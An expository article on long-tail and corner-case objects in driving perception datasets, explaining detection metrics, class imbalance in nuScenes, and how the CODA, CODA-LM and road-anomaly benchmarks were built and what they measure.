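# Rare Objects and Corner Cases in Autonomous-Driving Perception Datasets

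## How driving perception is trained and what counts as a rare object

A self-driving car needs a constantly updated description of where nearby vehicles and people are, how fast they are moving and in which direction. The perception system produces this description from sensor data, and a separate program called the planner uses it to steer and brake. Developers build perception systems by machine learning. They record driving, pay people to mark the objects in the recordings, and adjust a neural network until its output agrees with the marks. Cars and adult pedestrians appear in these recordings all the time, but strollers, animals and overturned trucks hardly ever do. Researchers use the term "long tail" for the many kinds of object or event that are each rare but are not rare when taken together. The long tail matters because the planner relies on the description it receives. Deniz and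 Koçyiğit (2026) point out in *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* that a car will not brake for a pedestrian who is missing from that description.

### From sensor data to labelled boxes

Most self-driving cars combine cameras with lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances and produces a three-dimensional cloud of points. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced one of the most widely used public driving datasets, compares these sensors with radar. Camera images record edges, colour and lighting, which help to tell a bus from a truck, but distance is hard to recover from them. Lidar locates objects accurately but gives much less information about what they are. Its points are sparse, and its range is typically 50 to 150 metres. Radar reaches 200 to 300 metres and measures speed directly, but its returns are even sparser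 than lidar's.

The detector is the part of the system that finds objects. A lidar detector turns the point cloud into a list of boxes, each with a position, a size, a heading, a class label such as "car" and a confidence score. In CenterPoint, a common design, the network converts the points into a map seen from above, marks the likely centres of objects, and predicts the size, heading and speed at each one. Other designs also use cameras, for instance by attaching to each lidar point the class scores an image network computed for the same spot.

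Training requires correct answers, which people supply. For nuScenes, two cars recorded traffic in Boston and Singapore, and the team picked 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each. Annotators at Scale AI then labeled two frames per second, drawing a three-dimensional box around every object that belonged to one of 23 classes and had at least one lidar or radar point on it. *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong et al., 2025) reports that Scale AI did not document its quality checks and that the nuScenes team later checked the annotations itself, track by track and box by box. During training, the network predicts boxes for a frame, a loss function measures how far they are from the annotators' boxes, and an algorithm changes the network's weights to reduce the difference. An object that the annotators did not mark does not serve as a positive example.

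### How researchers score a detector

To grade a detector, researchers run it on labelled recordings that they kept out of training. They usually decide whether a predicted box counts as a hit by its intersection over union (IoU), which is the area where the predicted and true boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover together. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1. If the true box is a square and the predicted box is the same square shifted sideways by half its width, the two share half a square and together cover one and a half. Their IoU is therefore one third, which is a miss under the common threshold of 0.5.

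Suppose a test contains ten pedestrians and the detector draws eight boxes, of which six match a pedestrian and two match nothing. Recall is the share of real objects found, here 6/10 or 0.6. Precision is the share of boxes that are right, here 6/8 or 0.75. Both depend on the IoU threshold for a match. If only four of the six boxes still match at an IoU of 0.75, and only two at 0.9, recall falls to 0.4 and then to 0.2. Average recall (AR) is the mean recall over the thresholds, here (0.6 + 0.4 + 0.2)/3 or 0.4. *Beyond Known Objects* (Zhang, Lu and Betz, 2026) uses the usual thresholds, from 0.5 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. AR ignores false alarms, so a detector could raise it by boxing everything in view. Testers therefore limit the number of boxes that count per image, often to 100.

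Average precision (AP) penalises false alarms and also depends on the confidence scores. The simplest version ranks the eight boxes from most to least confident and records the precision at each box that matches a real pedestrian. If the two false alarms rank fourth and seventh, the precisions at the six hits are 1, 1, 1, 4/5, 5/6 and 6/8. These add up to 5.38, and dividing by the ten pedestrians gives an AP of 0.54. If the false alarms ranked first and second, the same eight boxes would give an AP of only 0.36. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of the AP over all classes, so a two-class detector with an AP of 0.54 on pedestrians and 0.10 on cyclists has an mAP of 0.32.

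The nuScenes benchmark (Caesar et al.) matches boxes by the distance between their centres on the ground instead of by IoU, because a small position error can leave the predicted and true boxes of a narrow object, such as a pedestrian, with no overlap. It uses distance thresholds of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. An mAP from nuScenes is therefore not comparable with one based on IoU.

### Why an unlisted object becomes background

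A closed-set detector can only output the classes it was trained on, and Zhang and colleagues write that most deployed detectors are closed-set. The network computes a score for each of those classes and has no output for anything else. Deniz and Koçyiğit write that a detector trained on ten classes is therefore unable to report an eleventh.

Ordinary training also penalises the network for boxing unlisted objects. *Learning to Detect Every Thing in an Open World* (2021) explains how this happens. The network proposes many candidate regions in each image, and the training program sorts them into objects and background. It typically counts a region as an object if its IoU with the nearest annotated box exceeds 0.5, and as background otherwise. If "dog" is not on the list, annotators don't draw a box around a dog in the road, so even a region that fits the dog exactly counts as background.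 Each such image trains the network to give dogs lower scores.

The same paper tests how much this penalty matters. The baseline, a standard detector, was trained on 20 of the 80 labelled classes in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and tested on the rest. Its AR on the unlisted classes was 10.9 percent. For the alternative, the researchers cut out the annotated objects and pasted them onto backgrounds enlarged from a tiny patch of the same photograph, which left hardly any unmarked objects in the background. AR rose to 30.8 percent with no new annotations. At the single IoU threshold of 0.5, the share of unlisted objects found rose from 19.1 to 53.2 percent. The penalty therefore explains a good part of the failure, though the alternative still missed nearly half of the unlisted objects even at that threshold. The baseline's results also varied widely between classes, from an AR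 of 78.6 percent on bears to 0.4 percent on carrots, probably because the 20 training classes included several other four-legged animals.

A detector may treat an object outside its list of classes as background, or it may box the object under the wrong class, as Bolte, Bär and colleagues (2019) warn in *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving*. The wrong class is often less dangerous, because the car can still brake for a dog labelled "pedestrian".

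Zhang and colleagues measured the first of these outcomes on a detector trained on all 80 COCO classes. They compared its confidence scores, which run from 0 to 1, for objects and background by calculating the average shift needed to turn one distribution of scores into the other. This distance was 0.53 for listed objects but only 0.13 for unlisted ones. They then added a small module that also used the network's internal activations and the position and size of each box, and trained it on a few hundred photographs. The distance for unlisted objects rose to 0.54. Much of the information needed to find these objects was evidently in the detector but not reflected in its confidence scores.

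Newer systems depend less on a fixed class list. Deniz and Koçyiğit prompted SAM3, a model that outlines whatever a short phrase names, with 13 phrases such as "traffic cone" and "excavator", then used lidar to turn the outlines into three-dimensional boxes. The method needed no driving annotations, though someone must still think of the phrases. It reached an mAP of 0.298 on nuScenes, half the 0.596 of a lidar detector trained on human labels. Cars on the road also have protection outside the detector, such as the redundant sensors and emergency stops that Zhang and colleagues mention, so a missed label does not by itself cause a crash.

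### The long tail in one dataset

Annotation counts show how rare some classes are. A data card, *NuScenes Dataset*, lists 493,322 boxes for cars and 208,240 for adult pedestrians, but 2,066 for children, 1,072 for strollers, 503 for wheelchairs and 49 for ambulances. The listed counts add up to about 1.17 million of the dataset's 1.4 million boxes. The ratio between the most common class and the rarest is roughly 10,000 to 1. Caesar and colleagues give a ratio of 36 to 1 for KITTI, the older dataset that nuScenes was designed to improve on, because KITTI has far fewer and broader classes.

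Even these counts make the rare classes look better represented than they are. Each annotated object gets a new box twice a second, so one ambulance that stays in range for a whole scene accounts for about 40 boxes, and the 49 ambulance boxes in the list could come from two vehicles. The counts also don't measure natural prevalence, which is how often an object appears in ordinary driving before anyone selects scenes. The nuScenes team deliberately looked for scenes with ambulances and animals, so both are presumably even rarer on an average drive.

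Most of these classes do not count toward the score. The supplement to *nuScenes* (2020) explains that the official detection task reduces the 23 annotated classes to ten by merging similar classes and removing those with fewer than 10,000 annotations. Adults, children, construction workers and police officers are merged into one "pedestrian" class. Strollers, wheelchairs, animals, debris, ambulances and police cars are all labeled "void". Scarcity cannot be the only reason for removing classes, because one void class, objects that people push or pull, has 24,605 boxes in the data card.

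Merging a rare class into a larger one can hide a detector's failures on the rare class. According to the data card, children make up 0.9 percent of the merged pedestrian boxes. A detector that missed every child could still find 99 percent of the pedestrians, and nobody would notice the failure from its pedestrian score. A dropped class has no score, and detecting its members can even be penalized. Deniz and Koçyiğit note that a system loses points for placing a well-fitting box on a police car. The nuScenes mAP gives equal weight to each remaining class, so bicycles, with under 12,000 boxes, count as much as cars, while strollers are excluded.

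Other benchmarks have had the same problem, some of them more severely. KITTI had no overall score, and according to Fong and colleagues most papers simply compared results for cars at medium difficulty. Wilson, Qi and colleagues (2023) reported in *Argoverse 2* that KITTI evaluates three classes, the Waymo Open Dataset four and nuScenes ten. They wrote that nobody could use such data to assess the detection of strollers or wheelchairs. Their own dataset has 30 classes, 26 of which contain at least 6,000 boxes each, which they judged enough for training and testing. Researchers can compare accuracy with class frequency only for classes that are scored separately rather than merged or treated as void.

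### Definitions of a corner case

Class counts measure only one kind of rarity. A car can also encounter a familiar object behaving strangely or a familiar street covered in snow. Engineers call all of these "corner cases", but they do not agree on what the term covers.

Bolte and colleagues offered an early formal definition. As later papers quote it, a corner case exists when there is a "non-predictable relevant object/class in a relevant location". All three conditions must hold. An aircraft that enters the camera image may be unpredictable, but it is irrelevant to driving. An erratic pedestrian belongs to a relevant class but may be too far away to matter. The definition does not require rarity, so a person who darts out from behind a van meets it even if the training data contain many thousands of people. The prototype was narrower than the definition. In their prototype, prediction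 meant forecasting the next video frame, and only people and vehicles were treated as relevant, so a crate lying in the lane would not have counted.

In *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (2021), Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues adopted that definition and sorted the cases into five levels, ordered by how hard they should theoretically be to detect.

| Level | What is unusual | Example |
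|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Part or all of the image is corrupted | Glare at the end of a tunnel; dead pixels |
| Domain | The whole setting has changed | A car from continental Europe drives in Britain, on the left |
| Object | A thing absent from the training data appears | A bear in a residential street |
| Scene | Known objects appear in an odd place or number | A tree lying across the road after a storm; a demonstration |
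| Scenario | The danger or novelty lies in a sequence of events | A person steps out from behind a parked trailer |

The levels, with their concrete examples, suit someone planning which recordings to make. They were written for cameras. Later work regrouped them into sensor, content and temporal layers, which *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (2021) summarises. *One Ontology to Rule Them All* (2022) reproduces a version with entries for lidar and radar, such as interference between radar sensors.

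Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, object that lists of this kind are based on what people find strange rather than on what a given network was trained on. Their best example is the traffic jam, which such lists include as an anomaly. Automated systems from BMW and Daimler worked only in traffic jams, so jams were part of their operational design domain, the roads, speeds, weather and places in which a driving system is meant to work. Schmidt and colleagues instead define a corner case by the training data. If P is the distribution of sensor readings x and labels y in the training set, a new observation is a corner case when P(x, y) ≈ 0. An observation is therefore a corner case only relative to a dataset, and it stops being one once developers add enough similar examples.

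This definition is more useful for asking whether scarcity in training causes failures, but it drops Bolte's requirement of relevance, so an airship over the road would qualify. A workable definition keeps both conditions, making a corner case an object or situation that matters for a perception system's safety and rarely or never appears in its training data. The person behind the trailer fits this definition poorly. Schmidt and colleagues observe that the difficulty there is missing information and the need for cautious driving, since no detector can locate someone hidden from the sensors.

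### Three forms of rarity

Among perception cases, Schmidt and colleagues distinguish unknown categories from unknown variants of known categories. Breitenstein's scene level adds a third form of rarity, objects in unusual places.

A *novel class* is a kind of object absent from the detector's class list, such as a dog for a detector trained on cars, people and cyclists. Recording more dogs without labelling them does not help, and it may do harm, because the detector is trained to treat each unlabelled dog as background. The remedy is to add the class to the list or use a detector that does not depend on a class list.

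A *novel instance* is an unusual example of a listed class, such as an overturned truck or a person on crutches. The detector has the right label but must recognise an unfamiliar shape. More examples of the class should help if they are varied enough, so the argument that detectors fail because examples are scarce is most direct for novel instances.

*Contextual rarity* occurs when a familiar object appears in an unfamiliar place, arrangement or role, such as a row of cones closing a freeway lane. A detector may box every cone and score a perfect AP while the car fails to recognize that the lane is closed. Whether context affects the detector itself depends on its design. Schmidt and colleagues note that a known object in an odd place is not a corner case for a model that ignores location, but can act like an unknown object for one that relies on it.

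The class list determines the boundary between the first two forms. A stroller is a novel class for a detector trained on the ten nuScenes classes, but a listed, infrequent class for one trained to detect strollers. Children are uncommon members of a listed class in nuScenes only because the team merged them with adults. Results for one form cannot be assumed to hold for another, and a test set such as CODA, a collection of road corner cases, can contain more than one form.

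Rare objects weaken the mileage argument, which infers that a driving system is safe because its fleet has driven many miles with few serious crashes. Nearly all of those miles consist of common situations, so a good record over them is weak evidence of how the system handles objects the fleet has rarely encountered. The strength of the evidence from a given number of miles depends on how many kinds of hazard the fleet has not yet encountered and how often each occurs.

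## CODA: how the corner-case dataset was built and what it measured

CODA is a test set of road images in which annotators have drawn boxes around objects that many driving datasets omit from their class lists, such as dogs, strollers, barriers and traffic cones. Researchers from Huawei, the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Sun Yat-sen University published it in 2022 and ran standard detectors on it. The best detector had an average recall (AR) of 12.8 percent on CODA, compared with 40.4 percent on its training dataset. How much of that gap is due to rarity depends on how the team chose the objects and counted correct detections.

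### What the dataset contains

*CODA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) explains that earlier collections of unusual road objects were small, narrow or artificial. Lost and Found shows small objects in artificial scenes, Fishyscapes adds objects from the web to street photographs, and StreetHazards is computer-generated. BDD-Anomaly has 4,476 real objects, but only in two classes, trains and motorcycles.

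CODA has 1,500 images with 5,937 labelled objects in 34 classes. The team took them from three existing driving datasets.

| Source | Where recorded | Scenes | Labelled objects | Objects per scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | A mid-size German city | 309 | 399 | 1.3 |
| nuScenes | Singapore | 134 | 1,125 | 8.4 |
| ONCE | Various Chinese cities | 1,057 | 4,413 | 4.2 |

About 75 percent of the scenes have clear weather, 4 percent have rain, and 9 percent are at night. Bad visibility therefore can't explain most of the failures.

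To count as a corner case, an object had to meet two criteria. First, it had to pose a risk by blocking, or being about to block, a path the car could take. Trees and buildings beside the road don't qualify. Second, it had to be novel, either because it belonged to none of the common classes or because it was an unusual example of one. The team took its list of common classes from SODA10M, another driving dataset: pedestrians, cyclists, cars, trucks, trams and tricycles.

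These criteria resemble the two halves of the definition of a corner case, relevance to safety and scarcity in training. But the novelty criterion depends on a class list, not on how often an object occurs, so a traffic cone can meet it even if cones are common on the road. More than 90 percent of the objects in CODA belong to novel classes, so the dataset mostly tests how detectors handle objects they have no label for. Fewer than 600 objects are novel instances, such as an oddly shaped truck.

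### From a million scenes to 1,057

ONCE contains about a million scenes, too many for people to inspect. Li and colleagues therefore wrote a five-step program that identifies possible corner cases from the lidar points and the camera image, without using human labels.

1. The program deletes the lidar points at ground level. Otherwise it might attach patches of road to the objects standing on them.
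2. It groups the remaining points into objects. For each pair of neighbouring laser beams, it measures the angle between the longer beam and the line that joins the two points hit. A large angle means that the points probably lie on the same object.
3. It projects each group of points onto the camera image and draws a box around it, leaving out groups that are very small or far away.
4. It discards background. A second network, trained on German street scenes from a dataset called Cityscapes, assigns every pixel a class. The program drops boxes that largely cover road, pavement, buildings, walls, fences, poles, vegetation, terrain or sky.
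5. It discards whatever a trained detector already recognises. This detector, a Cascade R-CNN, had learned from millions of private scenes similar to ONCE. The program drops any box that overlaps sufficiently with an object the detector reports as a common class.

In the second step, the team set the angle threshold at 8 degrees, and the program separates two points if the line between them makes a smaller angle than that with the beam. Suppose two beams 0.2 degrees apart both hit the back of a van 10 metres away. The line between the two points is at nearly 90 degrees to the beams. If one beam passes the van and hits a wall at 15 metres, the angle is only about 0.4 degrees, so the program would put the van and the wall into separate groups.

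In the fifth step, Li and colleagues removed common objects with a detector, though they could have used ONCE's human labels. They chose the detector so that the method would work on unlabelled recordings and would keep the unusual cars and pedestrians that a detector misses. Human labels would have removed these along with the ordinary ones.

The program eliminated about 90 percent of the ONCE scenes. People reviewed the rest and kept 1,057, about 0.1 percent of the original million. The team used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to give each object a preliminary class. Annotators corrected the classes and boxes and added corner cases that the program had missed in the selected scenes. Two other annotators checked each person's work. For the much smaller KITTI and nuScenes datasets, the team skipped the program and picked scenes by hand, using objects that the original annotators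 had marked as uncommon.

The filtering steps were likely to remove some hazards. Li and colleagues removed ground-level points partly to suppress small things such as tin cans and thin branches, but the same step can delete a plank or a strip of tyre lying flat on the road. The fourth step could remove a fallen tree, because the network would probably classify it as vegetation. Annotators added missing objects only in scenes that had reached them, so a scene whose only hazard was a flat plank would have been discarded before anyone looked at it.

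The program was mainly useful for selecting which scenes people saw, and even in those scenes people found many of the objects themselves. Li and colleagues report in the appendix that the program's standard settings produce 1,522 boxes for the ONCE part of CODA, which has 4,413 labelled objects, so at most about a third of those objects can have had their own box from the program. When scored as a detector against the final labels, the program reaches an AR of 5.1 percent.

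The 0.1 percent also counts only scenes that passed every filter. Li and colleagues reasonably take it as a sign that corner cases are rare, but it doesn't measure how common they are in ordinary driving or how many miles a car drives between them. Estimating the share of dangerous objects a fleet has yet to meet, which matters for the mileage argument, would require a sample of ordinary driving that hadn't been filtered this way.

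### What the detectors scored

The team tested six closed-set detectors, with separate versions of each trained on SODA10M, BDD100K (a large driving dataset with a longer class list) and the Waymo Open Dataset. Of the several scores they reported, the main one covers all the labelled objects and ignores class names, so a box labelled "car" around a dog counts as a hit. Li and colleagues argue that detecting an obstacle matters more than naming it. A separate score covers only the common classes and requires the right label, with all vehicles merged into one class.

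The table shows AR in percent for a selection of the detectors. The last column allows each detector only ten boxes per image.

| Detector | Trained on | Its own dataset | All CODA objects | CODA, common classes | All CODA objects, ten boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | BDD100K | 40.4 | 12.8 | 27.5 | 4.8 |
| RetinaNet | SODA10M | 50.7 | 11.9 | 28.7 | 5.4 |
| Cascade R-CNN | SODA10M | 51.6 | 8.3 | 27.2 | 5.5 |
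| Deformable DETR | SODA10M | 49.4 | 7.2 | 34.6 | 3.6 |
| Cascade R-CNN with a Swin backbone | Waymo | 49.0 | 5.4 | 21.8 | 4.4 |
| ORE | SODA10M | 59.7 | 8.3 | 18.5 | 5.6 |

Some of the loss comes from poorly fitting boxes, and a planner may not need a tight box around a stray barrier. But even at the looser IoU threshold of 0.5, the best detector finds only 23.2 percent of the objects. Its AR also falls from 21.0 percent on large objects to 8.3 percent on medium ones and 4.1 percent on small ones.

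ORE, the last entry in the table, is an open-world detector, meaning it can label an object "unknown". It calculates a number called an energy from the network's outputs and uses the typical energies of known and unknown objects to tell the two apart. On CODA's novel classes, its "unknown" boxes reached an AR of 3.4 percent. Over all objects, it scored 8.3 percent, against 6.8 percent for Faster R-CNN, the closed-set detector it is based on. On common classes, it scored lower than Faster R-CNN, at 18.5 percent against 23.9 percent.

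These results may still overstate ORE's performance. The main paper mentions SODA10M's validation images as the data for estimating the energies. According to the appendix, Li and colleagues estimated them on those images and on "the whole CODA", then tested on all of CODA. The detector's weights didn't change in this step, but the rule for labeling an object unknown was based partly on the test objects. ORE's AR of 3.4 percent is poor given that advantage.

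The team also tested two few-shot methods, which adapt a detector using very few examples. Given one example of each of the 34 classes, DeFRCN had an AR of 6.7 percent when the class had to be right and 4.5 percent when it didn't. FsDet scored 4.9 and 4.2 percent. One example per class is evidently too few, but these results don't show how the methods would perform with a few hundred.

### How to read the 12.8 percent

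Cascade R-CNN's scores of 51.6 percent on SODA10M and 8.3 percent on CODA are not directly comparable, because they cover different kinds of object. SODA10M contains only the common classes, while over 90 percent of the objects in CODA are novel. A detector trained on SODA10M that boxed every common object in CODA perfectly, and nothing else, would therefore score less than 10 percent. If it kept its AR of 51.6 percent on the common objects and ignored the rest, it would score about 5 percent, which is lower than the actual 8.3 percent.

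The main score can be higher because it ignores class names. Cascade R-CNN's AR of 27.2 percent on common classes contributes less than 3 of the 8.3 points, since those classes make up under a tenth of the objects. This is approximate because the common-class score is an average over classes. The other 5 or 6 points must come mostly from novel objects that the detector boxed but labeled incorrectly. RetinaNet trained on SODA10M exceeds the 10 percent ceiling in the same way. The main score therefore reflects class lists more than scarcity.

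The common-class score is a better test of how detectors handle unusual examples of classes they were trained on. Cascade R-CNN's score on these classes still fell sharply, from 51.6 to 27.2 percent. Some of the drop may come from new cities and cameras, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, and the score is based on fewer than 600 objects.

Training on BDD100K gave the best overall result partly because BDD100K has a longer class list. CODA defines "novel" by SODA10M's classes, so some of the novel objects belong to classes that a detector trained on BDD100K has learned. RetinaNet's AR of 9.7 percent on novel classes after training on BDD100K therefore partly reflects classes it already knew.

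RetinaNet also benefits from the choice of metric, because AR doesn't penalise false alarms. When trained on SODA10M, it draws an average of 86 boxes per image, against 21 for Cascade R-CNN. With only ten boxes allowed, RetinaNet loses its lead, scoring 5.4 percent against 5.5 for Cascade R-CNN. That limit is harsh, since boxes around ordinary cars count towards it too. Drawing many boxes doesn't guarantee a high score, however. The part of Faster R-CNN that proposes regions before classifying them draws 1,000 boxes per image and still reaches only 8.1 percent.

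Li and colleagues had a good reason to prefer recall to precision. The annotators boxed only the corner cases, so under AP every correct box around an ordinary car would count as a false alarm, and a perfect detector would score badly. As a result, CODA can't measure how often a detector would make a car brake unnecessarily, and a car that stopped for all 86 of RetinaNet's boxes would be unusable.

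The selection process also lowers scores. The fifth step of the program removes objects that a detector recognises, which leaves a sample rich in failures. It also removes novel objects that the detector has boxed but mislabelled as a common class, such as a dog labelled as a pedestrian, even though the main score would count that box as a hit. Annotators could restore such an object only if they noticed its scene for another reason.

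The results are consistent with this effect. RetinaNet trained on BDD100K has an AR of 10.2 percent on the ONCE part alone and 12.8 percent on all of CODA. When weighted by the number of objects, these figures imply an AR of about 20 percent on the hand-picked KITTI and nuScenes parts, twice as high as on ONCE. The same calculation for Cascade R-CNN trained on SODA10M gives about 16 percent, compared with 5.6 percent on ONCE. Li and colleagues conclude that the automatic selection produced the hardest part of the dataset. The filter probably contributed, but the sources also differ in city, camera and kinds of object. On common classes, Cascade R-CNN has the same AR of 27.2 percent on the ONCE part as on the whole dataset, so the filter did not make those objects noticeably harder to detect.

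Li and colleagues also tested their program on corner cases it hadn't helped to choose. These came from the KITTI images, where people had reviewed every object that KITTI's annotators had labelled "misc". At an IoU of 0.5, the program found 44.9 percent of the large objects and 23.8 percent of the medium ones, while Faster R-CNN found 8.3 and 6.7 percent. Closed-set detectors evidently miss unlisted objects even when no detector has helped to select them. At a looser IoU of 0.3, Faster R-CNN found 28.8 percent of the large objects, so in some cases it had detected something but drawn the box badly. The KITTI part has no small corner cases, so the program's performance on small debris is unknown.

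Finally, the pooled score is a poor measure of how well a detector finds the rarest objects. Cones, barriers and similar traffic equipment make up most of the labelled objects because they are more common and tend to stand in groups, while some classes have only a handful of examples. A detector could raise its score substantially by learning to box roadworks equipment and still miss every dog. The boxes also don't test contextual rarity.

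### The larger dataset and CODA-LM

While the paper was under review, the team added 8,711 scenes with more than 28,000 new corner cases. The project's website, CODA (2021), now describes about 10,000 scenes and 43 classes. The test labels have been public since February 2024, so developers of newer models may have trained on them, deliberately or not.

In *VLM-C4L*, Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2025) reprinted the 2022 scores of the Waymo-trained detectors as their starting point, then selected 2,509 foggy images and 1,202 with glare from CODA. They fine-tuned detectors on such scenes while replaying a small set of ordinary Waymo images so the networks would retain what they had already learned. The detectors' AP and AR in fog and glare came close to those in normal conditions. Because fog and glare are unusual settings rather than unusual objects, these results can't replace the 12.8 percent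 figure.

Much of the newer work uses CODA-LM, a version of CODA for vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Automated Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models on Self-driving Corner Cases*. It covers 9,768 CODA scenes, with 4,884 for training, 4,384 for validation and 500 for testing. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, drafted the reference answers, and people corrected them.

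The benchmark has three tasks. In general perception, a model describes everything in the scene that could affect driving. In regional perception, it describes an object inside a red rectangle and explains why the object matters. In the third task, it gives driving advice. Regional perception doesn't test whether a model can find the object, which CODA was built to measure, because the rectangle already marks its location. General perception is closer to detection, though the model produces descriptions instead of bounding boxes.

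GPT-4, reading only text, compares each answer with the reference and scores it from 1 to 10. Researchers often multiply this score by ten. Chen and colleagues checked this method on 50 test samples, each with answers from two models. GPT-4 agreed with people on which answer was better in 84 to 90 percent of cases, depending on the task. GPT-4V, judging from the image alone, agreed in 69 to 76 percent. They didn't test whether GPT-4 favours answers worded like the references. Such a bias would help GPT-4V, which drafted the references.

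| System | General perception | Regional perception | Driving advice | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 44.5 | 51.3 | 47.8 | 47.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 45.4 | 69.2 | 60.8 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4V | 57.5 | 56.3 | 63.3 | 59.0 |
| RoboTron-Drive | 51.5 | 76.6 | 56.8 | 61.6 |
| CODA-VLM | 55.0 | 77.7 | 58.1 | 63.6 |
| Winner of the 2024 challenge | 58.7 | 83.4 | 74.3 | 72.1 |
| RAC3 | 64.3 | 84.5 | 74.6 | 74.5 |

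Chen and colleagues fine-tuned their own model, CODA-VLM, on the training and validation scenes. The 2024 challenge drew 116 submissions, and *ECCV 2024 W-CODA* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winner beat CODA-VLM by 13 percent. The scores for RoboTron-Drive and Qwen3-VL come from *Towards Safe Mobility* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). That paper's own driving model, UniVLT, averaged 60.2 on the same scale, so the newer driving models it compares are still well below the challenge winner. Qwen3-VL scored close to those driving models with no training on CODA-LM.

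*RAC3* (2024), a system built around Qwen2.5-VL-7B, has the highest score in the table. For each test image, it searches a store of CODA-LM images for the most similar one, then shows the model that image and its description as a worked example. This raised the mean score from 47.9 to 74.5 without fine-tuning the language model. The examples also show the model what a reference answer looks like, and nobody has measured how much of the gain comes from that and how much from recognizing the objects better.

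Scores from different papers may not be directly comparable. *RAC3* and Huang and colleagues both report a regional perception score of about 51 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, while Hu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Clearly, Reasoning Confidently*, report 67.9 for the same model. That 17-point difference is larger than many of the improvements these papers report. Most of the tested models are also small or several years old, so the results don't show how well the strongest current models would do.

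Hu and colleagues argue that models do poorly on rare objects because their original training data contained few of them. They left the main model unchanged and trained a small add-on with CODA-LM's labelled objects and lists of synonyms and visual features for each class. The add-on raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score from 67.9 to 75.4. The gain fits their explanation, but they didn't count how often the objects appeared in the original training data. Even before the add-on, the model also scored higher on barriers (70.9), one of the less frequent categories in CODA-LM, than on vehicles (66.5).

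Like CODA, CODA-LM contains only single images. *Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes CODA-LM's coverage as static, object-level anomalies. Neither dataset can test for dangers that develop over several seconds, such as a load working loose from the truck ahead.

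## Other collections of rare road objects, and how selection changes their results

Li and colleagues built CODA by filtering recorded traffic. Other teams have put objects on the road, pasted them into photographs, simulated them, or paid people to look through every image. Each approach captures some kinds of rare object better than others, and the choice strongly affects the results. One perception method scored 61.7 percent on one set of road obstacles and 0.8 percent on another.

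### Obstacles marked pixel by pixel

Lost and Found (2016) has 2,239 images of small objects that its makers placed on German roads and photographed with the same camera setup as the Cityscapes street scenes. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) describes the locations as small residential streets, industrial areas and big parking lots. A network has to mark every pixel that belongs to an obstacle, rather than draw boxes.

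*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) criticises the collection for its lack of variety. Its test images show nine types of object in 13 scenes, all in clear weather. It also labels children and bicycles as anomalies, although both appear in the Cityscapes training images.

Pasting rare objects into existing images takes much less work. For the main part of Fishyscapes, Blum and colleagues cut out animals, furniture and other things from a general photo collection and pasted them into Cityscapes images, 1,000 of which form a hidden test set. A program chose the sizes and positions at random, but put mammals more often in the lower half of the image and birds and aeroplanes in the upper half. It also added artificial fog to some images so that nobody could find the objects by comparing an image with the original. A second part of the benchmark used new objects from the web every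 three months.

Pasted objects can leave traces in an image, and a method might learn to spot the traces instead of the objects. Blum and colleagues therefore included a third part with real photographs from Lost and Found, 100 of them public and 275 hidden. They labelled the backgrounds and left out the children and bicycles.

Chan and colleagues made two test sets using only real photographs. RoadAnomaly21 has 100 images from the web, showing 26 types of object that don't occur in Cityscapes, such as unusual animals and vehicles. These objects can be anywhere in the scene. RoadObstacle21 has 327 images with 31 types of obstacle on the road ahead, including stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps. The team took most of these photographs itself. At least three people reviewed each labelled image, and the test labels are secret.

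The main metric for all these sets is pixel-level average precision (AP). Each method gives every pixel an anomaly score, and AP is high if the pixels of real anomalies rank above the rest. Large objects dominate AP because they have more pixels, so Chan and colleagues also counted whole objects. The best method of 2021 had a pixel AP of 85.1 percent on RoadObstacle21. But when a detection counted only with an overlap of more than one half, the same method missed 177 of the 388 obstacles and raised 158 false alarms.

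Those scores are now out of date. In April 2026, the *SegmentMeIfYouCan* page on Wizwand, a site that tracks published results, listed best pixel scores of 96.3 percent for RoadAnomaly21, 94.2 percent for RoadObstacle21 and 89.3 percent for Lost and Found. Small obstacles contribute few pixels, so a method with such a score could still miss many of them.

The 2021 results remain useful because Chan and colleagues ran the same methods on several collections. The table gives the pixel AP, in percent, for two of these methods. Embedding density learns which internal activations are typical for the network on Cityscapes and flags unusual ones. Maximized entropy trains the network on extra images with unfamiliar objects so that it makes uncertain predictions for them.

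| Test set | Images | Object types | Anomalous share of scored pixels | Embedding density | Maximized entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found, without children and bicycles | 1,043 | 7 | 0.8 | 61.7 | 77.9 |
| Fishyscapes, real photographs (public part) | 100 | 7 | 0.3 | 8.9 | 44.3 |
| RoadAnomaly21 | 100 | 26 | 14.4 | 37.5 | 85.5 |
| RoadObstacle21 | 327 | 31 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 85.1 |

Embedding density did well on Lost and Found but failed completely on RoadObstacle21, although both datasets show obstacles on a road. Chan and colleagues attribute such failures to the change of surroundings. Lost and Found has the same camera setup as Cityscapes, while RoadObstacle21 has many road surfaces that were absent from the method's training data. The method probably flagged the road itself as unusual.

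AP also depends on the share of pixels that are anomalous. A method that scored pixels at random would have an AP roughly equal to that share, about 14 percent on RoadAnomaly21 and 0.3 percent on the Fishyscapes photographs. A higher AP on RoadAnomaly21 may therefore only mean that its objects are bigger.

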